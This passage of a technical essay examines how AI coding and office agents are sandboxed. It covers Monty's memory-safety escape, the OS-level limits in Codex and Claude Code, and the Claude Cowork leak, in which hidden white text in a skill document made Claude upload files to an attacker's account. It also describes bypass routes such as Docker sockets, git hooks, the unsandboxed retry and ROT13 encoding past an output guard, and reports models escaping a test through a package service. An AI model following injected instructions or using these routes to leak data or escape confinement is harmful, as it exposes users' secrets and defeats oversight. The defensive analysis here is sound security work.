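The escape required two mistakes. The first involved the small part of Monty written in unsafe Rust, where the programmer, not the compiler, must ensure that memory is used correctly. Python objects refer to one another in complicated ways, and Rust's normal rules make it hard to change one object while reading another. Pydantic found the standard safe workarounds slow and complicated, so it wrote its own method, which was correct only if an object never disappeared or changed type while the interpreter was using it.

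The second mistake broke that condition. Monty frees an object once nothing refers to it, but two lists that contain each other would never be freed this way. A garbage collector therefore starts from a set of objects known to be in use, called roots, follows their links, and frees whatever it cannot reach. Pydantic had left some objects out of the roots, including a list that was being sorted.

Python lets a program supply its own function to order a sort. With the right function, an attacker could make the collector free the list during the sort and put their own data in the same place, which the interpreter would then treat as the list. This is a use-after-free, a classic way to take over a C program. In safe Rust, the same collector mistake would most likely have caused a crash or a wrong answer.

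Pydantic fixed the bug in version 0.0.16 by adding every object that the unsafe code relies on to the roots. It also reviewed the other unsafe sections and wrote that it was confident no memory-safety problems remained. That was a strong claim so soon after an escape, especially since Pydantic acknowledged that the collector's design does not prevent a programmer from forgetting another root.

### How much a bounty can show

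Monty changed the kind of bug an attacker needs. In n8n and vm2, guest code reached a powerful function that the sandbox had failed to hide. In Monty, Kwan had to corrupt the interpreter's memory, which generally takes more skill. The fix covered a whole group of objects instead of adding one more forbidden name.

Round two is modest evidence that such bugs had become harder to find. Participants had Pydantic's detailed account of the first escape, about two months to work, and the offer of twice the money. But the result doesn't show how many capable people tried. The 1.5 million requests in round one are a poor measure of effort, since a program can send thousands of near-identical requests. Someone who found an escape might also have kept it secret, because companies were already using Monty in production. Even Wasmtime, a much older and extensively tested project, had a critical compiler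 bug for about six years before anyone reported it.

The results also apply only to the versions and settings tested. Pydantic has since added many Python features, each with new code that could contain a mistake. The round-three server gave each session 10 MiB of memory and five seconds of execution, so a host with looser limits gives an attacker more memory or time to work with. The contests could not test the functions that other companies write for their own hosts.

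Prefect explained its sponsorship in Pydantic's announcement of round two. Its software runs Monty by default because Monty is light and fits inside an application, but Prefect noted that "Embedded also means a sandbox escape is a host compromise." It considered paying half the prize a cheap way to get serious researchers to test Monty.

Moving Monty into worker processes has only partly reduced that danger. A worker has no passwords in its environment, and its crashes cannot bring down the application. But Pydantic does not put a container, a system call filter or a virtual machine around it. Machine code running in a local worker can therefore make system calls with the permissions of the user who started the application, and can normally open that user's private key.

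A host can close this gap by running the workers under a separate user account with no access to anything valuable, or on another machine. Pydantic sells the second arrangement, where an escape reaches the machine running Monty instead of the one running the agent. The network connection adds a few milliseconds to each call, but that delay is worth accepting for a service that runs strangers' code beside its customers' data.

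## Codex and Claude Code: permissions enforced by the operating system

The operating system can give programs written in any language the outer barrier that Monty's local workers lack. Coding agents depend on this barrier to confine the compilers, test suites and package managers that isolates and Monty cannot run.

OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can both run these programs on the user's machine, with the tools and files already there. Both have the kernel block some of what each command tries to do, and neither needs a container image, the packaged file tree from which a container starts. These limits are permission rules rather than capabilities, because a command still opens files by name and, on macOS and Linux, still runs as the user.

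### Fewer prompts

Claude Code originally let the model read files freely and asked the user before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these prompts, or 97% in its other figures. It then added a sandbox, where commands can run mostly without asking the user. They can write to the project folder but have no network access by default.

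Anthropic reports that this cut permission prompts by 84%. The figure doesn't show how many harmful commands the sandbox stopped. Still, users are more likely to carefully read a request to leave the sandbox if they haven't just approved twenty routine commands.

### Seatbelt on macOS

Seatbelt is the sandbox built into macOS. A program called `sandbox-exec` takes a profile, which is a short text listing permitted operations, and starts a command under it. The kernel then checks the command's operations against the profile. This is a simplified example:

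```
(version 1)
(deny default)
(allow process-exec)
(allow process-fork)
(allow file-read*)
(allow file-write* (subpath "/Users/ana/report"))
```

The command can start programs and read any file the user can read, but it can write only inside `report`. It has no network access because no line in the profile allows it. Real profiles are much longer because ordinary programs also need other permissions, such as querying system settings.

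Codex writes a profile for the mode the user has chosen, so changing the policy only means generating different text. Claude Code's profile blocks all network connections except the one to a proxy that runs outside the sandbox and checks each destination.

### bubblewrap, seccomp and Landlock on Linux

On Linux, both products use bubblewrap, a small program that starts a command with its own view of the machine. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues examined the source code of eleven coding agents, as released by July 2026, in *Harness Engineering* (2026). The flags they found in Codex would give a command roughly like this:

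```
bwrap --ro-bind / / \
  --bind ~/report ~/report \
  --ro-bind ~/report/.git ~/report/.git \
  --dev /dev --proc /proc \
  --unshare-user --unshare-pid --unshare-net \
  python summary.py
```

The first line makes the whole disk visible but read-only. The second makes the project folder writable, and the third makes its Git folder read-only again. The `--unshare` flags give the command private views of user accounts, processes and the network. The private network has no connection to the real one, so even a program that ignores proxy settings cannot reach it.

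Containers use the same kernel features, and bubblewrap also relies on the host's kernel for protection. They differ in policy and packaging. A container normally starts from an image with its own copies of system tools, and the user adds folders to it. Codex starts with the user's real disk and blocks changes to most of it. The agent can therefore use the installed compiler and libraries without anyone building an image, but it can also read the private keys on that disk.

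Seccomp, another kernel feature, filters system calls. A filter can check the type of call and its numerical arguments, but not the text of a file path, so it can block a whole kind of connection but not access to one particular file. Codex uses a seccomp filter alongside bubblewrap. Claude Code has an optional filter that blocks Unix sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate. A private network does not block those that appear as files on the disk.

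Landlock lets a program without administrator rights give up access to everything except certain folders. The program cannot undo this later. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) describes how Codex used Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp to block the network. Codex has since moved to bubblewrap and keeps Landlock as a fallback.

All of these mechanisms act on the file the kernel actually reaches. If a script follows a link out of a writable folder, the kernel applies the rules for the link's target, whereas Deno checks only the link's location.

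Setting up the sandbox can make the rest of the computer less secure. Ubuntu 24.04 and later restrict the private user accounts that bubblewrap needs, because these accounts have given attackers a way to reach kernel bugs. Anthropic tells users to exempt only bubblewrap. This is safer than the command in OpenAI's *Sandbox*, which lifts the restriction for every program on the computer.

### Restricted tokens on Windows

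Windows has no ready equivalent of bubblewrap. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* explains how OpenAI built one and why it rejected AppContainer, the native Windows sandbox. AppContainer is capability-based and provides strong isolation, but it suits applications whose needs the developer knows in advance, and Codex runs shells, Git, Python, build tools and whatever else the model chooses. The same objection applies to most of the capability designs described so far.

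OpenAI used write-restricted tokens instead. A token records a process's identity and privileges. Windows normally allows a write if the user has permission. With a write-restricted token, it also checks a second list of identities, at least one of which must have permission too. Codex creates an identity that belongs to no real person, puts it on that list, and gives it permission to write in the project folder but not in `.git`, `.codex` or `.agents`.

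The first version could not reliably block network access. It directed web traffic to a dead address and put fake SSH programs ahead of the real ones, but any program could bypass these measures by opening its own connection. Windows Firewall rules could not target a restricted token.

Codex now runs commands under two extra Windows accounts, and the firewall blocks all outgoing connections from one of them. Creating the accounts and firewall rules requires administrator rights. The new accounts cannot normally read the user's home folder, but OpenAI wanted the sandbox to be able to read whatever the user could, so the setup program gives them permission.

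On native Windows, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox. To use its sandbox on a Windows machine, the user has to run Claude Code inside WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux on Windows.

### Child processes and outside helpers

When a sandboxed command starts another program, the kernel applies the same limits to it. A package manager can run an installation script, which starts a compiler, which starts a linker, and none of them can write outside the permitted folders. This solves the problem with Deno's `--allow-run`, where a subprocess gets the user's ordinary authority. But all these programs share one policy, as in Willison's emulated Linux.

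The limits do not apply to programs that were already running. If guest code can reach Docker's socket, it can use Docker to start a container with the user's whole disk mounted in it. Docker runs outside the sandbox and acts with its own authority, like the compiler in Hardy's story. On macOS, guest code can also use Apple Events, which are messages between applications, to make another application launch a program outside the sandbox. Claude Code blocks Apple Events by default.

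Guest code can also leave behind code that the user later runs. Git hooks are scripts that run automatically on events such as a commit, so guest code that could write one would gain the user's full authority at the next commit. Codex makes the project's entire `.git` folder read-only. Claude Code protects the hooks and Git configuration, as well as shell startup files, editor settings and its own configuration. It also stops commands from creating the files that would make Git treat the project folder as a second repository with its own configuration.

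Neither product can protect the build scripts, because editing them is part of the agent's job. If the agent adds a harmful line to a build script and the user later runs the build in an ordinary terminal, that line runs outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* recommends working on a separate Git branch and reviewing the changes.

### Default access in the two products

These are the usual defaults for local work:

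| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox at first launch | On | Off until the user turns it on |
| Reading | Almost any file the user can read | Most of the machine, including private keys and cloud credentials |
| Writing | Project and temporary folders, except protected paths | Project folder, a temporary folder and folders the user adds, except protected paths |
| Network | Off; Codex asks before using it | Through a proxy whose list of permitted hosts starts empty |
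| Native Windows | Own sandbox | No sandbox |

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* lists what runs outside it. The tools for reading and editing files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules. Local MCP servers, which supply the agent with extra tools, run with the user's full access. Hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain points in a session, also run with full access.

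Blocking a file for shell commands therefore does not block it for Claude Code's Read tool. Hidden text in the sales file could cause the model to read the private key with that tool, and the sandbox would not prevent it. A permission rule that denies the Read tool access to the key is better because Claude Code also applies it to sandboxed commands.

In Codex, the sandbox covers both commands and built-in file operations. MCP servers, app connectors and browser control have their own rules.

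Claude Code can also ask to run a command outside the sandbox after it fails inside. The user normally decides, but earlier approvals still apply. For example, if the user has already allowed all `curl` commands, a failed `curl` command can be retried outside the sandbox under that approval. In the mode that skips permission prompts, the retry runs without asking, and commands can reach any host unless the user has locked the list of allowed hosts. Anthropic admits that a command can get out of the sandbox through a persuasive injected prompt or because a tired user approves it. Users can turn the retry off.

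The two products also behave differently when the sandbox cannot start. By default, Claude Code runs the command anyway. Its `failIfUnavailable` setting makes the program exit instead, which is safer for anyone who relies on the sandbox. On macOS, Codex refuses to run a command if Seatbelt cannot enforce the chosen policy.

### Writing the sales policy

The sales script can now be ordinary Python, and it can use pandas. Suppose the project folder contains only the script and a copy of the sales file. In Codex, the user could write this profile:

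```toml
default_permissions = "sales-summary"

[permissions.sales-summary.filesystem]
":root" = "deny"
":minimal" = "read"

[permissions.sales-summary.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"." = "read"

[permissions.sales-summary.network]
enabled = true
allow_local_binding = true

[permissions.sales-summary.network.domains]
"reports.internal" = "allow"
```

The profile denies access to the whole disk, then permits reading the project folder and the system folders that common tools need. When two rules conflict, Codex applies the more specific one. The script can't write anywhere, and it can contact only the reporting service.

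The `allow_local_binding` line is there because a host called `reports.internal` probably has a private network address. OpenAI blocks such addresses by default, even if the host is on the list, so that guest code cannot reach local services by accident.

The equivalent for Claude Code is a JSON file:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
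    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/"],
      "allowRead": ["~/sales-task"],
      "denyWrite": ["~/sales-task"]
    },
    "network": { "allowedDomains": ["reports.internal"] }
  }
}
```

This is looser because it denies only the home folder and leaves the rest of the disk readable. Claude Code may also ask the user about other hosts, unless another setting makes it refuse them.

Under either policy, the kernel blocks the script from opening the private key, and the script has no direct route to the attacker's server. For the reporting service's password, Anthropic offers a form of credential injection. The script's environment variable contains a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real password in requests to a permitted host. To do this, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, using a feature that Anthropic still calls experimental.

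The network rule is much broader than the `post_summary` function in Monty. The script can send any kind of request to the reporting service, with no 500-character limit, and could delete old reports if the password allowed it.

### Settings that ran before the user trusted the folder

A policy is only useful if an attacker cannot change it. Claude Code reads some settings from the project folder, and the project's author wrote those settings. It shows the prompt "Do you trust this folder?" when a user opens a new project, but earlier versions read the project's settings before showing it.

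An attacker could therefore put a hook in a repository's settings file. When a developer downloaded the repository to review a proposed change and started Claude Code, the hook ran before the question appeared. The sandbox would not have restricted the hook, since hooks run outside it.

Anthropic received reports of three such flaws between mid-2025 and January 2026. In each case, Claude Code processed something from the folder before the user agreed to trust that folder. The fix was to make Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading or running any project configuration.

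Before version 2.1.285, a repository in a folder the user had trusted could turn the unsandboxed retry back on, even if the user had turned it off in their own settings. Such a repository can still name commands that should run outside the sandbox, but Claude Code ignores these exceptions if the user turns off the retry through the `--settings` option at startup. Loading the sales policy this way is therefore safer than saving it as a personal default.

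### Sandboxes in other coding agents

Of the eleven agents in the study by Barbaste and colleagues, only Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI have their own operating-system sandbox. The Codex and Gemini CLI sandboxes work on macOS, Linux and Windows. Gemini CLI also removes environment variables that look like passwords or keys before running a command.

Three more (OpenHands, Mini-SWE-Agent and Hermes) can run commands in containers or other separate environments, although Hermes applies no operating-system limits when it runs them locally. The other five (Mistral Vibe, Pi, OpenCode, Aider and OpenClaw) have no built-in isolation.

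Barbaste and colleagues describe such sandboxes as among the features that take the most work to build, but found that codebase size did not explain which tools had one. Hermes has about 642,000 lines of code and OpenCode about 578,000. Instead of using such a sandbox, OpenCode analyses each command's text before deciding whether to allow it. That can catch an obviously dangerous command, but `npm test` does not show what a project's tests will do.

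Users can also put an agent inside a separate sandbox. *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026), a comparison from Kudelski Security, covers nono, Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and OpenShell. Nono is an open-source tool that uses Landlock on Linux, and Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) reports that its limits last for the life of the process. Because nono can wrap the agent itself, the limits also cover the agent's file tools and any hooks or MCP servers it starts. A newer feature gives each tool call its own permissions instead of one broad set for the whole session.

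In September 2026, TNG Technology Consulting tested Claude Code's sandbox, nono and two of its own products against six kinds of attack, using a fake application with a file of API keys. Its *AI Insight #5* reports that none of the four blocked every attack, but all were better than no sandbox.

### Why the agents can read so much

Compilers and package managers look for files all over the disk, including in the home folder, so blocking reads breaks many of them. Codex and Claude Code rely mainly on the network limit to stop programs from sending secrets out. If the employee in Anthropic's February 2026 exercise had used Claude Code's default sandbox, programs inside it could still have read the cloud credentials file, and only the network limit could have stopped them from sending the credentials out.

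That is a weak defence, because anything a command prints goes back to the model, which may have other tools that can send it elsewhere. A command that can contact even one host may also be able to leak a file, if that host accepts uploads.

According to the programming site Arrange Act Assert, when a Claude Code user blocks the home folder and then permits the project inside it, every file in the project becomes readable again. This includes `.env` files, where developers often keep passwords, so the user has to block those separately. Claude Code's commands also inherit its environment variables, including any secrets in them, unless the user lists the ones to remove or hide.

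A user should also check that the rules work. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model*, a guide for the university's Codex users, warned in April 2026 that Codex could read almost anything on a computer regardless of its configuration. OpenAI now documents profiles that block reading, which are still in beta. Codex can run a single command under a profile, so a Linux user can test whether the private key is out of reach:

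```
codex sandbox linux --permissions-profile sales-summary \
  cat ~/.ssh/id_ed25519
```

If the key appears on the screen, the profile isn't working.

### When a build fails

Strict rules often stop legitimate work. *Custom coding agent sandboxing with nono* describes trouble under the default sandboxes because the developer kept the build files for the Go programming language in unusual folders. Anthropic's troubleshooting guide describes many other failures. Docker commands do not work in Claude Code's sandbox. Most database programs cannot connect, because they ignore the proxy. On macOS, some common command-line tools cannot verify secure connections.

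If a tool only needs to write to one more folder, the user can allow that folder and keep the command in the sandbox. This still carries some risk if the folder is a shared build cache, because a malicious script could plant something there for a later build outside the sandbox to use.

The quicker remedy is to exempt the whole command from the sandbox. Anthropic's example is `docker compose`, which starts containers according to a file in the project. Claude can edit that file inside the sandbox and then run the command outside it, so a modified file could give a container access to the user's home folder. The user may still see a permission prompt, but it shows the same command as before the edit.

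makandra's *Restricting Claude Code's sandbox configuration* shows how exceptions can accumulate in a sensible policy. The software company's recommended settings block reading the home folder and turn off the unsandboxed retry. They also exempt every Git command and open all Unix sockets. Git can start other programs through hooks and aliases, and the open sockets may include Docker's. Either exception could give back the access that the first rule removed.

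These exceptions matter most when the agent runs unattended. Anthropic says its command sandbox is not enough by itself for fully unattended runs, because it constrains only shell commands. The company recommends running the whole agent inside another boundary, such as a container or virtual machine.

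## Claude Cowork's file leak: what a network permission grants

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, had a boundary of this kind from the time Anthropic released it as a research preview in January 2026. It ran generated code in a virtual machine that had access to little beyond the folder the user had chosen, and an egress allowlist limited where the code could connect. Two days after the release, a security company showed how an attacker could still get the user's files out through a destination on the allowlist.

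### How the files got out

PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrates the attack on a folder of confidential property documents. The user connects the folder to Cowork and then uploads a Word document from the internet. The document looks like a skill, a set of instructions that helps Claude with a particular kind of work, but it also contains instructions hidden in white, one-point type. When the user asks Cowork to analyse the folder with the skill, Claude reads the hidden instructions and follows them.

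The text contains instructions for Claude to upload the largest file it can find to Anthropic's Files API, a service that stores documents for Claude to work on. It also includes the attacker's API key. The Files API puts each upload in the account whose key comes with the request, so a loan estimate containing partial Social Security numbers goes to the attacker's account without Cowork ever asking the user for approval.

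The egress proxy checked the request's destination, `api.anthropic.com`, and correctly let the request through because Cowork must contact that address to work. The code stayed inside the virtual machine and read only files the user had shared. PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, for this demonstration, but in a separate test the stronger Opus 4.5 leaked customer records the same way.

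Cowork launched with this weakness even though Anthropic already knew about it. *Claude Pirate*, an October 2025 post on the security research blog Embrace The Red, describes the same kind of upload from Anthropic's chat service. The chat service's default network setting was called "Package managers only", but the first domain it permitted was `api.anthropic.com`. The researcher, Johann Rehberger, reported the problem on 25 October. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope, then said five days later that it should not have done so.

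### What one entry on the list allows

Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. After the leak, it suggested treating each entry as a "capability grant", because allowing a domain allows every function that code can reach through it. Cowork needed `api.anthropic.com` to send text to Claude, but the same entry permitted file uploads to anyone's Anthropic account. Strictly speaking, the entry is still a permission rule, and Anthropic was describing how much one rule can allow.

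A permitted service may also have bugs. OpenAI (2026) reports that in July 2026, models allowed to use the network only to install packages during a security test broke out through the package service and then attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

Allowlists work much better when an attacker has no way to collect data from the permitted destinations. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, gave agents a fake secret and had them read web pages with hidden instructions to send it out. An allowlist of destinations the attacker couldn't collect data from stopped every leak, however persuasive the page was. A guard that searched outgoing text for the secret failed when the model encoded the secret with ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter by thirteen places.

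`api.anthropic.com` was an open destination because an attacker can get an account there. GitHub and the public package registries, which coding agents often need, are open in the same way. Rehberger thought it quite possible that other entries on Anthropic's list allowed similar attacks. An allowlist also needs a proxy that applies it correctly. SecurityWeek reports that Claude Code's network sandbox once allowed all traffic when it was set to block all traffic.

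### The deputy's two sources of authority

Much like the compiler in Hardy's story, Claude had authority from two sources. The user had let it read the folder, and the attacker's key let it write to the attacker's account. The attacker could not read the folder, and the user had no reason to write to that account, but Claude could do both in one command.

Hardy objected that Tymshare's system used one mechanism to tell the compiler which file to write and another to authorise the write. Cowork's network rule had a similar split. The proxy checked only that the request's domain was on the allowlist, while the key in the request determined whose account received the file.

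An agent is harder to protect than a compiler because the hostile request arrives in content the agent reads rather than as a command. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that this content can be a document, an email or a tool's reply, and that the service at the end of the chain can identify the caller but not the text that led to the call. In the Cowork leak, Anthropic's servers received a valid key and an ordinary upload.

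### The repair

Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts requests to Anthropic's API. The proxy forwards only requests that carry the session token Anthropic issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects requests that use the attacker's key. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something from the web, which would be another way to send data out.

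The token identifies the user's session and grants the right to use it, so the proxy now checks whose authority a request uses as well as its destination. This is close to Hardy's solution and to Rehberger's October 2025 proposal that the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

Anthropic could not make this check on its servers, because a request from Cowork looks the same there as one from any other customer. But with the proxy inside the virtual machine, guest code that gained administrator rights there might be able to interfere with it. Cowork now runs in Anthropic's cloud by default. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* describes a proxy outside the sandbox, which guest code cannot reconfigure or bypass, and session tokens that expire within hours. The keys for services the user has connected never enter the sandbox.

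### The phishing test

A key check like Cowork's would not have helped in Anthropic's February 2026 phishing exercise. Claude sent cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs because the user's own prompt told it to. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done so too.

Limits on files and network connections would have worked because they do not depend on anyone's intentions. Using both is safer. If the credentials had been sent, because of the prompt, to the attacker's account at a permitted service, as in the Cowork leak, a check on the destination alone would have let them through.

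After the exercise, Anthropic's staff shared the working prompt on internal Slack, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The staff added a distinctive string to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### Credential injection, step by step

The attack in the exercise also needed a credentials file that Claude could read. Credential injection removes the need to keep one in the sandbox.

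Deno Sandbox uses a placeholder, as Claude Code does. When the host creates a sandbox, it gives Deno the real key and a list of the destinations that may receive it. Guest code reads only the placeholder, a long string beginning `DENO_SECRET_PLACEHOLDER_`, from the environment variable and puts it in its request. If the destination is on the key's list, the proxy outside the microVM replaces the placeholder with the key and forwards the request. Any other destination can receive only the placeholder, which Deno points out is useless there.

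According to Deno's documentation, a sandbox can contact any address unless the host sets `allowNet`. The list attached to a key does not limit where guest code can connect, so if a host protects its key but forgets `allowNet`, guest code can send any file in the sandbox to any address.

Cloudflare's Dynamic Workers need no placeholder. The host writes a gateway function and sets `globalOutbound` to it, so the gateway receives every outgoing request from the guest code. The guest code sends its requests without a key. The gateway adds the key if the destination domain matches, then forwards the request. The sample code in Cloudflare's *Egress control* adds a key for one domain but also forwards requests to all others, so a host that copies it should add a check that blocks unapproved destinations.

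Containers and microVMs make this harder because programs inside them encrypt their web traffic before it reaches the gateway. In *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026), Cloudflare describes creating a temporary certificate authority for each sandbox and making the sandbox trust it. The proxy can then present itself as the destination, decrypt the request, run the host's gateway and open a new encrypted connection to the real service. Programs that ignore the sandbox's list of trusted authorities will refuse to connect.

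The same article describes an alternative in which the host gives the sandbox an identity token to exchange for a short-lived key, but many services do not accept such tokens.

### The sales script with a hidden key

Deno's microVMs run in the company's cloud, so suppose that the reporting service has a public address, `reports.example.com`. The host uploads a copy of the sales file and creates the sandbox like this:

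```ts
await using sandbox = await Sandbox.create({
  allowNet: ["reports.example.com"],
  secrets: {
    REPORT_KEY: {
      hosts: ["reports.example.com"],
      value: process.env.REPORT_KEY,
    },
  },
});
```

The model can then write ordinary Python:

```python
import csv, json, os, urllib.request

with open("sales.csv") as f:
    total = sum(float(row["amount"]) for row in csv.DictReader(f))

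request = urllib.request.Request(
    "https://reports.example.com/summaries",
    data=json.dumps({"text": f"Total sales: {total:.2f}"}).encode(),
    headers={"Authorization": f"Bearer {os.environ['REPORT_KEY']}"},
    method="POST",
)
urllib.request.urlopen(request)
```

If the text hidden in the sales file makes the script print `REPORT_KEY`, the model receives only the placeholder. The user's private key is on another machine, and the proxy blocks connections to the attacker's server.

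The script can still do anything at `reports.example.com` that the key permits. If the key can also read reports, the script could print last month's payroll report for the model to see. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a design for AI agents in healthcare, likewise says that an attacker who takes over the agent can use the design's credential proxy but can't get the keys behind it.

Substitution also does not stop a script from using a different key. If anyone can open an account with the reporting service, the hidden text can include a key to the attacker's own account, and the script can upload the sales file to that account. This would be the same kind of leak as Cowork's, but through another company's service. If only the user's company has accounts, the attacker has no key to supply.

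Hiding credentials from guest code leaves much of the risk from excessive permissions, by one vendor's own estimate. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* describes 16 checks that Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) ran on their own company's credential-injection product, which passed them all. Guest code could make an authenticated request to GitHub, but the key did not appear in its environment variables, in common credential files or in requests it sent to three echo services, which return whatever they receive. They also rated several threats before and after adding the product, on a scale up to 25. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, while the score for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These are rough judgments from people with a product to sell, so the smaller reduction is more persuasive than the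 larger one.

### Filtering requests or offering a function

The host can narrow what the script does with the key by filtering its requests. On Cloudflare, a gateway for the sales script might be:

```js
export class ReportGateway extends WorkerEntrypoint {
  async fetch(request) {
    const url = new URL(request.url);
    if (url.origin !== "https://reports.example.com" ||
        url.pathname !== "/summaries" ||
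        request.method !== "POST") {
      return new Response("Not allowed", { status: 403 });
    }
    const headers = new Headers(request.headers);
    headers.set("Authorization", `Bearer ${this.env.REPORT_KEY}`);
    return fetch(request, { headers });
  }
}
```

This gateway permits only new summaries. It also overwrites any key the script puts in the `Authorization` header, which would stop the simplest version of the Cowork attack.

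The gateway still has gaps. It does not check the part of the address after the question mark, where some services accept a key. One such service is FRED, a source of economic data, which Kenney and colleagues ran into when their product put the key in a header and the request failed. The gateway also forwards all the script's other headers. Some web frameworks have a header that turns a POST request into a deletion, so a script could use it to get a deletion past the check on the method. Gaps like these are the main reason Varda and colleagues prefer wrappers to filters. Anthropic's experience is also a warning, since its virtual machine held but its custom proxy failed.

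A sandbox can instead block the network and supply a function such as `post_summary`, which builds the request itself, so the script has no headers or addresses to manipulate. Cloudflare calls this the most secure way to design a sandbox. This design can also shorten prompts. Varda and colleagues describe a chat room with three functions in a few lines of TypeScript, while a standard description of the same operations as web requests is several times as long.

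The drawback is that somebody has to write and maintain a function for every operation the agent needs. The prompt also has to describe these functions, whereas the model's training data may already cover a popular service's web interface. For a coding agent that uses Git, a package manager and a dozen other tools that make their own web requests, filtering those requests is often the only practical choice. A filter can at least change during a run. Cloudflare's example permits access to GitHub and npm while the agent installs packages, then turns off web access before the rest of the work.

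A function can also accept values that an attacker chose. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined three toolkits that developers use to connect models to functions, including one from the payments company Stripe. By default, none of them checks whether the values in a call are permitted. If a model can call a function that changes where a merchant's payouts go, the toolkit will accept an attacker's account number as long as it has the right format. Mellafe Zuvic's fix compares each value with a list of approved accounts that the model cannot edit. An early version let through a payment whose amount was NaN, the special value "not a number", because comparing it with the spending limit did not produce a refusal.

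*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) proposes a compromise between filtering and writing a function for every operation. The agent asks a local program (the broker) for permission to make one kind of web request. The permission fixes the method, destination, path and structure of the request's contents. The broker rejects any key that the agent supplies, adds the real one, and removes credentials from the reply in case the service repeats them. In the paper's tests, the broker added about 0.15 milliseconds to a local web request.

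When a prompt asked for the API key, agents that held the key directly revealed it every time, while agents using CapSeal never did. The tests are weaker evidence that CapSeal prevents misuse of a hidden key, because the agents that held their keys made no unauthorised requests either.

A request with the right structure can still carry the wrong text, such as a customer list in place of a summary. For the sales script, the host could replace `post_summary` with a function that accepts only a number and writes the summary sentence itself. The script could still hide a few digits of a customer's phone number in the total. The host would also have to write another function if someone wanted a total for each region.

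## PORTICO and CaMeL: permissions that expire and permissions attached to data

In most of the sandboxes described so far, the host decides at the start what guest code may reach, and that decision holds for the whole run. An agent that needs to post one sales summary can therefore keep calling the posting function until the run ends. These sandboxes also check each operation separately. After a script reads the sales figures, the sandbox keeps no record of which variables or outgoing requests contain them.

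Two research systems each address one of these gaps. PORTICO withdraws a permission when the step that needed it ends. CaMeL labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may read it, and checks the labels before passing the data anywhere.

### PORTICO: a contract for each task

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) defines lingering authority as a temporary permission that an agent can still use after the reason for granting it has passed. For example, a coding agent may need permission to edit a second file for one fix. If the permission remains after the fix, the agent can still use it to follow a hidden instruction it reads an hour later. PORTICO is a program that sits between a coding agent and its tools, and grants and revokes temporary permissions during the run.

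The host first supplies a task contract that lists the files and commands the agent may use from the start, the extra permissions it may request, the events that end each extra permission, and the actions PORTICO must always refuse, such as `git push`.

When the agent needs something extra, it sends a request that names the resource and the kind of access. PORTICO looks for a matching entry in the contract and ignores the agent's reasons for asking. If there is a match, PORTICO creates a handle, such as `g0001:r1`, and adds it to the tools the agent sees at the next step. A handle is close to a true capability. It names one resource and carries the right to use it in one way, and the agent cannot invent a working handle because PORTICO keeps its own record of the live ones.

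PORTICO closes a grant only after a trusted event, such as a passing test that PORTICO itself launched, a new phase announced by the program running the agent, or a person's decision. A message from the model saying that it has finished doesn't close the grant. After closure, PORTICO removes the handle from the agent's tools and rejects any saved copy, much as Bob's forwarder stops working when Alice turns it off. To get the same access back, the agent needs a new grant, which requires a fresh trusted event.

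### A timeout edit, step by step

In Santos-Grueiro's main example, an agent has to pass an optional timeout setting from `src/api.py` to `src/serialization.py`. It starts with access to the API file, that file's tests and a command for running them.

| What the agent does | What PORTICO does |
|---|---|
| Tries to read `notes/packaging.md` | Refuses, because the contract forbids it |
| Requests access to `src/serialization.py` | Finds a matching entry and adds handles for reading and writing the file |
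| Reads and edits the file through the handles | Allows both |
| Runs the tests, which pass | Closes the grant and removes the handles |
| Tries an old handle again | Refuses, because the handle has expired |
| Tries the packaging notes again | Refuses, as before |

A fixed rule could allow the serialization file or forbid it, but could not allow it for the middle steps only.

After a grant closes, the agent still has the file's contents in its context and can repeat them through any tool it can still use.

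### Tests with and without revocation

To isolate the effect of closure, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that never revokes permissions. Both systems started with the same permissions, made the same grants at the same steps, and completed all ten runs without breaking the contract. PORTICO then rejected all ten attempts to reuse an expired permission, while the other system allowed them all. In six scripted cases where the later action was a forbidden write, PORTICO blocked every write and the other system allowed every one. The results were the same in six cases with a live model, which covered file writes, Git changes and network requests.

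These results show that revocation works as designed, but they don't measure how often agents misuse old permissions, because the live model received a planted instruction to reuse its handle. Santos-Grueiro says these cases don't estimate how often an attack would succeed.

Another test compared two versions of PORTICO to see whether an agent should be shown actions that it cannot currently use. Both enforced the same rules, but one showed the agent a wider range of actions. Neither let through a forbidden action in 20 runs. PORTICO blocked 67 proposals with the narrow range and 84 with the wide one. In eight other tasks, however, it blocked 48 with the narrow range and 39 with the wide one, so the first result may not hold generally.

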